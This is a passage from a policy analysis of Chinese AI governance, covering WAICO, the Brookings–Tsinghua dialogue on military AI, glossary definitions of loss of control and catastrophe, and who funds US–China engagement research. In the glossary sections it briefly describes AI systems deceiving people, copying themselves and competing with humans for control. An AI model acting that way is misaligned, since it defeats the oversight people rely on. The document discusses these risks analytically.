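Chinese policy on open-source AI is harder to reconcile with safety. The Action Plan promises a compliance system and technical guidelines for open-source developers, which Concordia took as a sign that safety was becoming part of the open-source agenda. Colville replied that Chinese companies and industry associations had long known about the dangers but had offered no concrete fixes. He thought the obvious fixes would make models less accessible and so conflict with national strategy.

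Wang is more worried about censorship. A developer abroad can adapt an open Chinese model for local use, but its political bias may remain. She cites a single chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Her other evidence is more mixed. Open models at least let developers try to remove the bias, and some foreign companies did try with a DeepSeek model, with varying success, while others did not.

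Semafor's *Token diplomacy* compares cheap Chinese models to China's solar panels and electric cars, which set industry standards by selling in huge numbers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China made the related point in DigiChina's forum that popular open models give China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Neither argument depends on the models being unsafe or politically biased.

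### Sovereignty and rights

The hawkish reading is strongest on sovereignty. Wang argues that China's wording puts state law ahead of international human rights standards in governing cross-border digital services. The texts also leave out rights that AI directly affects. The Action Plan mentions privacy and data security but not freedom of expression or access to information. This omission fits China's conduct at home. Wang cites a December 2025 ASPI report, which found that China was using AI models in minority languages to deepen surveillance and control of ethnic minorities. By contrast, Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations.

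Some of her other evidence is weaker. She counts it against China that it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. But only the Council's members, the European Union and the other countries that had helped draft the convention could sign it then, and China was not among them. She also notes that China declined to back two international statements on military AI, but the United States declined to back the second one too.

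China's proposals attract many governments because they emphasize sovereignty. Johanna Costigan wrote in the DigiChina forum that China's promises probably carry more weight in countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. The CAC issued its own initiative on governing AI agents in July 2026, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That principle appeals both to authoritarian governments that don't want to be lectured and to democracies that don't want to copy their rules from the EU or the US. Costigan doubted that Beijing would apply it to Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

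### Aid and the United Nations

In his July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The training averages about 1,000 places a year across all developing countries, which is modest for a program that critics describe as a bid for global influence. The centers could matter more, because officials who learn on Chinese systems may later buy them.

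Developing countries want this kind of help. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most groups outside government put safety first, while governments put capacity building first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund for skills, data and affordable computing power, which overlaps heavily with what WAICO offers.

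Graylin described two ways to understand the overlap. WAICO may be a parallel institution, meant to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding, or it may be a natural partner for the proposed fund. He thought the first view was right about China's intent and the second about what WAICO would do. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), takes the first view. It points to Xi's phrase "true multilateralism", which it says China increasingly uses to justify parallel institutions under its leadership.

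The history partly supports CEIAS's reading. In 2023 China wanted to discuss a new institution within the UN framework, and three years later it founded one outside it. But Magliveras points out that the UN's efforts cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI. A country that wanted a working institution, whatever its motives, might also have given up waiting for the UN. Guterres attended WAICO's signing, and one of its official functions is to promote convergence with the UN process. Magliveras suggests that WAICO's work could influence what the UN adopts, which would suit China very well.

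### Disputes about facts and disputes about motive

Much of this argument is about why China makes these proposals, and so about how it will behave when safety conflicts with its other goals. Hardly anyone denies that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, that China's proposals neglect free expression, or that China would gain influence from WAICO.

Colville infers China's motive partly from the 2017 AI plan, which he reads as treating international status as the main benefit, and from a 2018 speech in which Xi compared AI to the lead goose that sets a flock's course. Both predate the Initiative, and China's leaders may have changed their minds since. His better evidence is an official expert commentary on TC260's governance framework, which says the framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. That commercial motive also gives China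 a reason to make the safety measures work, because foreign customers may notice if they fail.

The same event can be read as outreach or as part of a campaign. In spring 2026, two Chinese experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, groups their appearance with Chinese diplomacy at the UN as part of an "offensive". An engagement-oriented writer would call it a useful exchange of views, and the experts' remarks are not enough to show which reading is right. Analysts' views also do not always match where they work. Carnegie, whose China specialists usually favor engagement, also published *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), which describes a broad Chinese effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance.

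### What has happened since July 2025

If the Action Plan's safety measures were serious, someone should have started carrying them out by now. For example, a Chinese agency or WAICO might have taken responsibility for shared testing. WAICO has not yet done so. Its agreement lists addressing AI risks among its purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras identifies in it is safety testing or sharing information about threats. SESEC lists WAICO's work priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. In November the foreign ministry spokesman stressed practical cooperation with developing countries and did not mention safety. WAICO could still take up testing through its work on technical standards, but for now it has adopted the Action Plan's development goals and left out most of its safety measures.

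This complicates the argument in the Nature commentary, which urged governments to join WAICO because of China's record on regulation. It does not fully confirm the hawkish reading either. Analysts who expect WAICO to spread Chinese standards can point to its mandate to align governance rules and technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body that includes six of WAICO's founding members, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. But WAICO is still being set up and has had little chance to impose anything. Schaefer, who sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States, noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful, and wanted to see a broader range of countries join.

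Colville wrote that Xi's public commitment to open-source cooperation made a U-turn "an impossibility". Graylin writes that Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering export limits on the country's most advanced models, but that the heads of Chinese AI labs told him they felt no pressure to stop releasing theirs. Xi praised open source again that month. Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about dangerous AI or about losing technology to foreigners. If China does restrict its models, that would be evidence of concern about safety only if the reason is the danger of AI.

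Graylin suggested watching whether any member of the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries, seeks observer status at WAICO. He favors taking part as an observer and in technical work on evaluation standards, arguing that an arrangement that serves Beijing's interests can still be better than none. A government that shares Wang's view of China's motives could accept this argument. It could propose a joint test for weapons-related misuse, refuse any standard that includes political content, and find out fairly quickly whether the other members were interested. Even full members can leave with a year's notice.

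## What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published

Between October 2019 and June 2026, Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held 14 rounds of private talks in which Chinese and American experts discussed how AI could start or worsen a war. They met in third countries, including at least three times in Munich, and online during the pandemic. Outsiders know much less about these talks than about China's proposals to other governments, which are public and carry its leaders' names.

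### How the talks began and who takes part

Several participants described the dialogue's early years in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each country built military AI because it expected the other to. They began with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had also started between two superpowers and then spread. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings suggested the talks to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, at a forum in July 2019.

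Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds. Zheng writes in *China-US relations*, an article for the South China Morning Post, that they discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, how international law applies, and how people should oversee such weapons. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, later took over the American team. Its members have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games, and David Edelman, a technology scholar and former official. The Chinese team draws on more than 20 experts, including scholars of diplomacy, cybersecurity and military law.

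In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024), like Concordia, observe that foreign policy and military experts dominate unofficial talks on AI. They warn that this can narrow the talks to geopolitics at the expense of technical safety. Sun Chenghao is in a position to know, because he takes part in the Brookings dialogue. But the article cites a piece from Concordia's newsletter, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

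Before the early rounds, each side wrote private memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, each has a reason to cut corners too. The teams also worked through imaginary crises, at first on paper and later in games with Chinese and American players on the same side.

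### Who wrote what

The dialogue has published very little that both teams signed.

| Publication | Date | Whose text it is |
|---|---|---|
| Project reports | Various | Each side's own |
| Statement of shared understandings | April 2024 | American account of what both sides agreed |
| Glossaries | August 2024 to January 2026 | Parallel American and Chinese definitions |
| Article on military AI governance | After July 2025 | Published together, in separately signed parts |
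| Essays on misuse by terrorists and criminals | March 2026 | Chinese side only, in Chinese |
| Essays on AI in both countries | June 2026 | Chinese side only, in English |

Meserole said the teams published nothing about the dialogue for its first few years, but Fu and Allen described its topics publicly after three rounds.

In April 2024 Brookings listed the two teams' points of agreement. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and avoiding excessive harm, and should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the teams needed a glossary.

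The wording of this statement is clearly American. It mentions a "notable lead over China" and advises Washington to win allies' support for "its vision", language that Tsinghua's experts would hardly have signed. The point about nuclear weapons is the best supported, because Chinese participants have since endorsed it under their own names and the two presidents adopted it in November 2024. The phrase "oversight or control" may hide a disagreement. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could exercise that judgment before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, which someone who insists on control might not accept.

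The closest thing to a joint text is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an article by two American and two Chinese participants. In it, Sisson divides an AI crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, an AI-enabled system acts, the action does harm, and the harmed state responds, perhaps with AI weapons that start the cycle again. Governments would normally rank such dangers by multiplying probability by seriousness, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Sisson suggests they could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or begin with the technology closest to use.

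The other three authors then respond separately. Kahl points out that an observer can't easily see whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and that allowing enough access to check might expose military secrets. He therefore favors steps such as giving notice of exercises that involve AI. Sun warns that "human control" often means a person who formally approves what the machine has already chosen. Xiao devotes much of her part to American export controls and alliances and concludes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward".

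Edelman, by contrast, has said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. If trust has to come first, Washington would probably need to ease its technology restrictions before the two sides could do much. If shared interests are enough, the two sides could agree to announce exercises while the restrictions stay in place.

The six essays that Tsinghua CISS published in Chinese in March 2026 are more surprising. CISS had discussed the subject in Munich with Brookings and, separately, with a Swiss mediation group. Sun wrote that American export controls are mainly meant to win a technological competition, but that they also help keep powerful models away from unidentified users. He proposed multilateral export controls on such models. Xiao wanted developers to restrict the release of any model with a proven ability to help make weapons of mass destruction or to deceive people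 in sophisticated ways. Both proposals are hard to reconcile with Beijing's complaints about export controls and its promotion of open models. Since the essays are in Chinese, they were probably not written just to be polite to Americans.

Xiao's essay also shows how much trouble *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", causes Chinese writers. She regretted that governments had moved from "AI safety" to "AI security", and to say so she needed a second word, *anquanhua* (安全化), roughly "securitization". When she wrote that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, she had to add the English because the two names are identical in Chinese.

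Tsinghua CISS says the five essays of June 2026 draw on earlier sessions, but they present personal arguments rather than a record of those sessions. Qi Haotian of Peking University made the most specific proposal, a crisis channel that the two sides would use only to find out whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that the two countries should look for red lines both could accept.

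### Two definitions of loss of control

The five official nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of discussion, and Xiao told the webinar that this had encouraged the two teams. But the teams produced separate glossaries. Brookings (2024) took many of its definitions from Pentagon documents. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) begins with weapons, and Tsinghua CISS cites a 2011 PLA dictionary in the Chinese original. Separate definitions have an advantage, because vague wording in a joint definition can hide a disagreement. However, it would be wrong to quote either glossary as the view of "the United States and China".

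Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on January 20, 2026, more than six years after the talks began. Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry on "loss of control" that same day, so the last term Brookings added must be that one, which is also the most relevant to AI safety.

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. They name possible causes, including misalignment and a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

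Li Qiang, a military law scholar who shares his name with China's premier, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He says that Chinese writing has no established definition of the term for AI, and offers his own, under which control is lost if a system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

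The first half of Li's definition makes it much broader than the American one. Suppose a military drone mistakes a bus for a tank, and its operator notices and switches it off. The drone was not doing what people intended, so this would be a loss of control under Li's definition but not under the American one. Li also follows version 2.0 of TC260's framework in including terrorists who learn from AI how to make weapons. A Chinese expert and an American expert who both say they worry about loss of control could therefore have quite different events in mind.

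The two definitions do overlap on the danger that most concerns AI safety researchers, which is that AI might one day copy itself and compete with people for control. But Li's entry quotes this warning from TC260's framework, so it is not separate evidence of Chinese concern.

Li's most original suggestion is to apply to AI systems the two tests that international law has for whether a state controls an armed group. The "overall control" test is met if the state funds or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If an autonomous weapon chose a target that nobody had ordered it to attack, the state that planned its mission might still have overall control of it but would lack effective control. The choice of test could therefore affect whether the state is responsible for the attack.

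The entry's English version says that developers "will be required to" test their models regularly for a risk of loss of control, while the Chinese version says only that they test regularly. The Chinese wording is safer to rely on because the passage comes from TC260's framework, which is not binding.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. For an existential risk, the same thresholds apply to the whole world. The figures below apply the 20% threshold to rounded populations.

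| | Population | 20% of it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.4 million | 80,000 | Catastrophic |
| United States | 340 million | 68 million | Catastrophic |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million | Catastrophic |
| World | 8.2 billion | 1.6 billion | Existential |

A disaster that killed 50 million Americans would not qualify on population alone, because that is just under 15% of the country. The same definition would cover an accident that permanently injured 80,000 people in Iceland. A pandemic that killed 15% of the people in every country, about 1.2 billion in total, would be neither catastrophic nor existential by this measure, though it might still qualify if it also disabled half of a country's infrastructure.

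The infrastructure rule can be much easier to meet. A cyberattack that shut down half a country's infrastructure for an afternoon would count as catastrophic even if nobody died, because the definition sets no minimum duration.

The glossary also uses "existential" in a weaker sense than most writing on AI risk, where it usually means human extinction or something equally permanent. A disaster that harmed a fifth of humanity would be horrific, but the species would survive it. But an AI system that gradually took power from people without injuring many of them might not meet either threshold. The numbers do give the two sides something definite to argue about, which was part of the glossary's purpose.

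These thresholds come from the American side. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 risk terms in Munich in February 2025, and each team wrote its own definitions for nine of them. Brookings added nine more terms the next month, including these two, so the Chinese experts presumably defined them as well. Li's entry on loss of control gives no numbers and refers to risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity".

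The Chinese participants don't all like the word "existential". Dong Ting, who works on the glossary, argued in a September 2025 article on Tsinghua CISS's website that defining AI's risks had become a strategic game. In her view, American talk of existential risks from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Xiao uses the term freely, and in the joint article she urged the two countries to discuss "how to prevent existential risks".

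### What the public record leaves out

Schneider said that the war games had shown where the two sides disagreed or misunderstood each other, but she gave no examples. She also said that the teams had proposed different kinds of scenarios, which revealed a lot about what each side saw as the biggest dangers. Outsiders would learn more about Chinese fears from a list of those scenarios, without names, than from another statement of common ground.

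One disagreement came up in public, at the January 2025 webinar. Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese team seemed more skeptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across the board. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar, agreed that current methods would not lead to it. Dong replied that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years, and Xiao described a fierce debate within China, which an American summary of "the Chinese position" would have left out.

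Readers also can't easily tell whom the participants speak for. Schneider said that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Yet many of them are close to government. CISS does commissioned research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and Singer and colleagues count Fu Ying among the experts with strong government connections. A Chinese participant who raises an idea might be passing on a ministry's view, testing the American reaction to it, or just thinking aloud. Readers can't tell which from the published texts, and the American participants may not always know either.

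Outsiders also can't tell which subjects either side refused to discuss. The 11 terms left undefined in Munich may have been too sensitive, or the teams may have run out of time. The published accounts of the agenda are hard to reconcile. Dong wrote in June 2026 that disinformation had barely entered US–China talks on AI, but Schneider had said in January 2025 that the dialogue's scenarios included it. Dong may have meant that there had been little serious discussion of cooperation on disinformation, or may have been referring to other talks.

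Meserole thought that privacy in the early years, along with dinners and side conversations, helped build trust between the teams. People also tend to repeat official positions when they expect to see their words in print. But secrecy means that most claims about the dialogue's success come from its participants.

### The argument over unofficial talks

In a podcast published by Brookings, recorded in Geneva and dated July 1, 2026, Hass told Edelman that he had heard skepticism about Track II talks from people inside and outside government, and asked what people without official posts could contribute. Edelman replied that such talks explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He said busy officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every problem. Track II can hope to supply better ideas than official talks,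 he said, though it can never claim better access.

That is a good answer to the charge that unofficial talks are useless, but it doesn't make the talks good evidence of Chinese intentions. Beijing can safely let its scholars explore an idea because it can disown what they say, which also means it isn't committed to any of it. Later in the conversation, Edelman himself went further, saying it was significant to hear "out of Beijing" that technology was moving faster than the government could keep up, but he didn't say who had told him.

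Hass added that progress was "jagged", with unproductive meetings followed by sudden advances. But if the organizers expect runs of poor meetings, an outsider can't use one as evidence against the dialogue.

Both men are participants, and Hass was asking a friendly question. A tougher question might have been what the Chinese side had said in seven years of private talks that it would not have said in public. Sun's partial defense of American export controls in the March 2026 essays is one possible answer, because it is unusual. But he published it himself, so readers did not need the private talks to learn of it.

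### Can talks on military AI reveal fear of uncontrollable AI?

In these texts, "out of control" usually describes a military crisis, whereas an AI safety researcher would expect it to describe an AI system. The American glossary defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" as a technical chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, or a situation where they can't tell which actions will make the conflict worse. The definition doesn't require the AI to deceive or resist anyone. Qi's essay also often uses "loss of control" to mean escalation between armed forces. Sisson lists seven ways a crisis could begin and mentions "malicious AI" only in parentheses, as an example of an error that nobody can identify.

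The agreement on nuclear weapons doesn't settle the question either, because a government that thought AI was perfectly obedient but sometimes wrong would still want a human to make the decision.

The war games have a similar limitation. Lu recalled that no player wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans involved. But Schneider had deliberately written scenarios about accidents that neither country would want, without showing which side was responsible. This was a sensible way to get rivals talking, though it also made agreement very likely whatever the players thought about advanced AI.

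The participants' remarks on civilian AI are more useful. Kahl wants the two countries to cooperate on loss of control alongside their military talks. Sun lists it among the non-military subjects, where he sees more room for cooperation. Xiao writes that unofficial US–China talks have covered loss of control as well as AI's use in cyberattacks and biology. These clear statements by named people show that the subject is acceptable among Chinese security scholars with government ties.

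Readers abroad sometimes take them for more than that. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by an American research group that warns about superintelligence, includes Xiao's call in April 2025 for the two countries to address AI's existential risks. The call is a promising signal from a well-connected scholar whose job includes promoting dialogue with Americans, but it is much weaker evidence about the PLA, which would have to keep China's military AI under control. In January 2025 Schneider said that the American side was still waiting for China to publish policies on military AI like those the Pentagon had already released.

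## Who pays for US–China AI engagement research

Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to an April 2024 Brookings statement that does not include the amounts. The Berggruen Institute is a Los Angeles think tank with a research center at Peking University. Minderoo is the charity of the Australian mining family behind Fortescue, which sells most of its iron ore to China. These ties could make both organizations want calmer relations with Beijing. Neither is known mainly for concern about AI catastrophes.

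Carnegie and the Oxford groups have taken money from funders who worry about the risks of advanced AI. One is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants that Coefficient recommends. The other is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

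### The disclosed grants

Most of the donors publish their own records. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) describes a grant for AI governance research led by Matt Sheehan, and Open Philanthropy described an earlier grant for the same project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list Tallinn's money for Oxford.

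Both donors also support the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues bring together senior scientists from China and elsewhere. Participants at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for verifiable red lines. Good Ventures records two grants to the forum, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two more.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
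|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie (Sheehan's project) | Open Philanthropy | $597,717 over two years | March 2022 | International AI governance |
| Carnegie (Sheehan's project) | Open Philanthropy | $443,732 over two years | April 2025 | International AI governance and frontier AI companies |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Jaan Tallinn | $219,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Jaan Tallinn | $719,000 | 2025 | General support |
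| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Jaan Tallinn | $311,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants | Not given | AI policy |
| Safe AI Forum | Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | $300,000 and $150,000 | 2025 and 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

Tallinn's figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may not become grants. Of the $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, $239,000 was matching money that the lab could receive only if it raised the same amount from other donors by September 30, 2026. The other $480,000 had no such condition.

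The sums are small by the standards of AI philanthropy. Carnegie's two grants come to about $1.04 million. In October 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The 2025 grant to Carnegie provides $222,000 a year. Losing it would barely affect Carnegie, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year, but a project with a handful of staff might have to let someone go.

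Between 2020 and 2026, the Ford Foundation gave $1,744,950 to Carnegie's Asia Program, where Sheehan is a senior fellow. That is more than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined, but this table omits it because it was for research on China's growing influence in developing countries, and its stated purpose does not mention AI.

Much less is publicly known about Concordia AI's income. Concordia disclosed its consulting fees in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, but the disclosure did not name any companies, give amounts or mention donations.

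Concordia helps leading AI companies develop safety frameworks, as Brian Tse explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview. It also ranks companies' models in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor. The names of its clients therefore matter more than their total fees, because with the names, readers could check whether Concordia treats paying companies more leniently than others.

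### How a grant could affect the findings

Donors can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't ask for particular conclusions. Carnegie's 2025 grant came from a call for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, within a program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A proposal to study how Chinese police use face recognition would have been harder to justify.

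The new grant also mentions frontier AI companies, whereas Sheehan's two papers on the policy funnel covered news feeds, delivery apps and deepfakes. The donor's interests may have encouraged this shift, but DeepSeek had become world-famous three months before the award, so almost any analyst of Chinese AI would have been looking at frontier companies by then.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue offers a rough comparison. Its donors were not focused on AI catastrophe, and the two teams took more than six years to publish definitions of loss of control. Donors' influence on the choice of questions could explain that timing, but so could the teams' backgrounds, since military and foreign policy experts would probably have started with weapons whoever was paying.

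Funding can also affect hiring. All of Tallinn's grants in the table are for general support, which can pay for staff as well as particular reports. An organization with this backing probably attracts applicants who already worry about advanced AI, and after a few rounds of hiring its staff may find that worry too obvious to question. The grant records can't show whether this has happened, because they don't list who applied or was turned down.

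The need to renew a grant puts more direct pressure on researchers. Someone whose money runs out in two years knows what the donor cares about and may avoid findings that make the subject look unimportant. Sheehan's record is some evidence against this. He published both papers on the policy funnel within two years of the 2022 award. He called information control the overriding goal of the rules he studied, and none of the requirements he traced covered loss of control. A donor worried about uncontrollable AI is unlikely to have asked for those findings, yet Open Philanthropy funded him again. The second grant was about a quarter smaller per year, but that could have many ordinary explanations.

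Donors and researchers may also agree before any money changes hands. The grant then changes nobody's mind, but it affects how many people with each view can afford to write. Suppose five analysts of Chinese AI fear a catastrophe and five don't, and donors support all five who do but only one who doesn't. A reader who counts the published reports will find that five out of six experts are worried, even though every analyst is sincere and none has changed position.

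Panels of outside evaluators recommend grants for Tallinn's fund, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. Three of the six members of the 2025 main panel have ties to work that presents Chinese views on AI to Western audiences. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares lead MIRI, the research group that collected promising Chinese statements on AI governance. Nathan Labenz hosts The Cognitive Revolution, where he has interviewed Tse and discussed Concordia's 2026 findings. The main panel accounted for $351,000 of the lab's $719,000. The announcement doesn't break that figure down by evaluator, and the process favors projects that excite at least one member, so any of the three may have been indifferent to the lab or opposed to it.

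The evaluators also had different interests. A separate panel, which the fund calls the Fairness Track, accounted for half of the money recommended for the Oxford China Policy Lab in 2024. It also accounted for about half of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's money in 2025, when the main panel recommended nothing for the initiative. Overall, though, about 86% of the money in the fund's 2025 round went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that sorted the round's 89 organizations.

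### The same donors also fund the case for chip controls

Many of Open Philanthropy's other grants don't support a friendlier policy toward China, which suggests that it isn't paying for one. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to start CSET, more than 50 times what it has given to Sheehan's project. The next year two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued in a paper for Brookings that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. The United States adopted restrictions of this kind in October 2022. The $55 million supported some of the most influential advocates of export controls, though it was not a payment for the controls, since CSET does a great deal of other work. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI research at CNAS, which has published proposals to stop the smuggling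 of AI chips into China.

Tallinn's grants follow a similar pattern. In 2025 his fund recommended $1,022,000 for a technology and security center at the RAND Corporation, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Researchers at all three have supported strong controls on AI chips. The three were due to receive more than twice as much in total as the two Oxford groups, although, like the Oxford groups, they also work on many other subjects.

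Tallinn also led the first large investment in Anthropic, in 2021. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has lobbied for chip controls, so if his financial interest affected his giving at all, it would make him less likely to fund engagement with China.

These grants are easier to understand if the donors mainly want to keep the most dangerous AI under control. Talks with Chinese scientists and limits on China's supply of chips might both help with that. The two approaches can also conflict, as Xiao Qian's criticism of American export controls in her article with Brookings experts shows. In effect, the same philanthropy funds people on both sides of the argument over export controls.

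The charge that this money buys engagement is therefore weak. There is much better evidence that funders favor people who take catastrophic risk seriously, whatever those people think of Beijing. If the funding biases the research, it is more likely to affect which dangers get attention than how kindly authors write about the Chinese government. The research would then give too much space to loss of control and too little to surveillance. The ASPI writers make a similar complaint, though they do not blame donors.

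### Who pays the critics

Organizations that take a harder line on China have sponsors with interests of their own. The Australian government founded ASPI in 2001, and its defense department still provides the institute's core grant. ASPI's annual reports also list funding from the US State Department and arms manufacturers. These sponsors have at least as much reason to want research on Chinese threats as Tallinn has to want research on AI risk.

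When the Trump administration froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025, ASPI had to suspend some of its research on China. This shows that a sponsor's decision can determine whether certain questions get studied, though it isn't evidence that Washington ever told ASPI what to conclude. There is no equally clear example among the grants for engagement.

In *Red Lines* (2026), a report on how China's advanced AI threatens American national security, CNAS says that it does not lobby and that it names all its donors on its website every year. Those donors have included arms manufacturers and Open Philanthropy. A reader who dismissed Carnegie's work because of its AI donor would have to be equally suspicious of some of CNAS's work, which usually leans toward the opposite view.

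The positions of the Jamestown Foundation and the China Media Project are also a poor basis for guessing their motives. Alex Colville compared the companies' safety pledge with the national standard. Both documents are public, so anyone who reads Chinese can check his comparison without knowing who pays him. Funding matters more for claims that readers can't check, such as what Sheehan's unnamed advisers told him or how well a private dialogue went.

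### Political attacks on the donors

American critics of this philanthropy have mostly been concerned with US regulation. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. This report comes closer to documenting influence than most such stories because it connects a funded organization to a specific government text, but it doesn't show that the donor asked for any part of the order.

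In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that a few billionaires connected with effective altruism had paid for a network of groups that spread fear of AI to bring about heavy regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

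Sacks had a point about concentrated funding. Two donors appear repeatedly in the public records of this small field, and several organizations would be in trouble if both stopped giving. But this concentration doesn't show that the fear is insincere or mistaken. Open Philanthropy is also hard to describe as an enemy of technology, since in March 2025 it had announced a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

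Sacks's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the idea that these donors are soft on China. He wanted American companies to sell more AI technology abroad and opposed some of the chip restrictions that researchers with this funding had defended. He objected to them partly because he thought they were too restrictive.

### Telling influence from association

Almost any two organizations in this field can be connected indirectly. For example, Tallinn's fund recommended $756,000 in 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and GovAI's profile *Brian Tse* lists the founder of Concordia as an affiliate. This shows only that Tse has had a connection with an organization that Tallinn supports, not that Tallinn has a direct link to Concordia. The profile appears to be years old, since it still calls Tse's company "Concordia Consulting", and Concordia appears on neither the 2024 nor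 the 2025 list of Tallinn's grants.

The Safe AI Forum has a much firmer connection to FAR.AI, the safety research organization. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that the forum began as a FAR.AI project in 2023 and later became independent. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, then joined its board in a personal capacity. That gives him a stake in dialogue with Chinese scientists, but his jailbreak test results were unflattering to Chinese companies, and other researchers can repeat the tests.

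Some documents have ties to more than one institution. In January 2026 Carnegie published Blomquist, Singer and Hogg (2026), *Soft Power*, written evidence to the British Parliament. According to a note, the views are the authors' own and not an official position of the Oxford China Policy Lab, which Kayla Blomquist directs and Scott Singer co-founded. A member of Parliament can't tell from the note whether Carnegie, the lab or neither paid for the work, and the two have different main donors for AI research.

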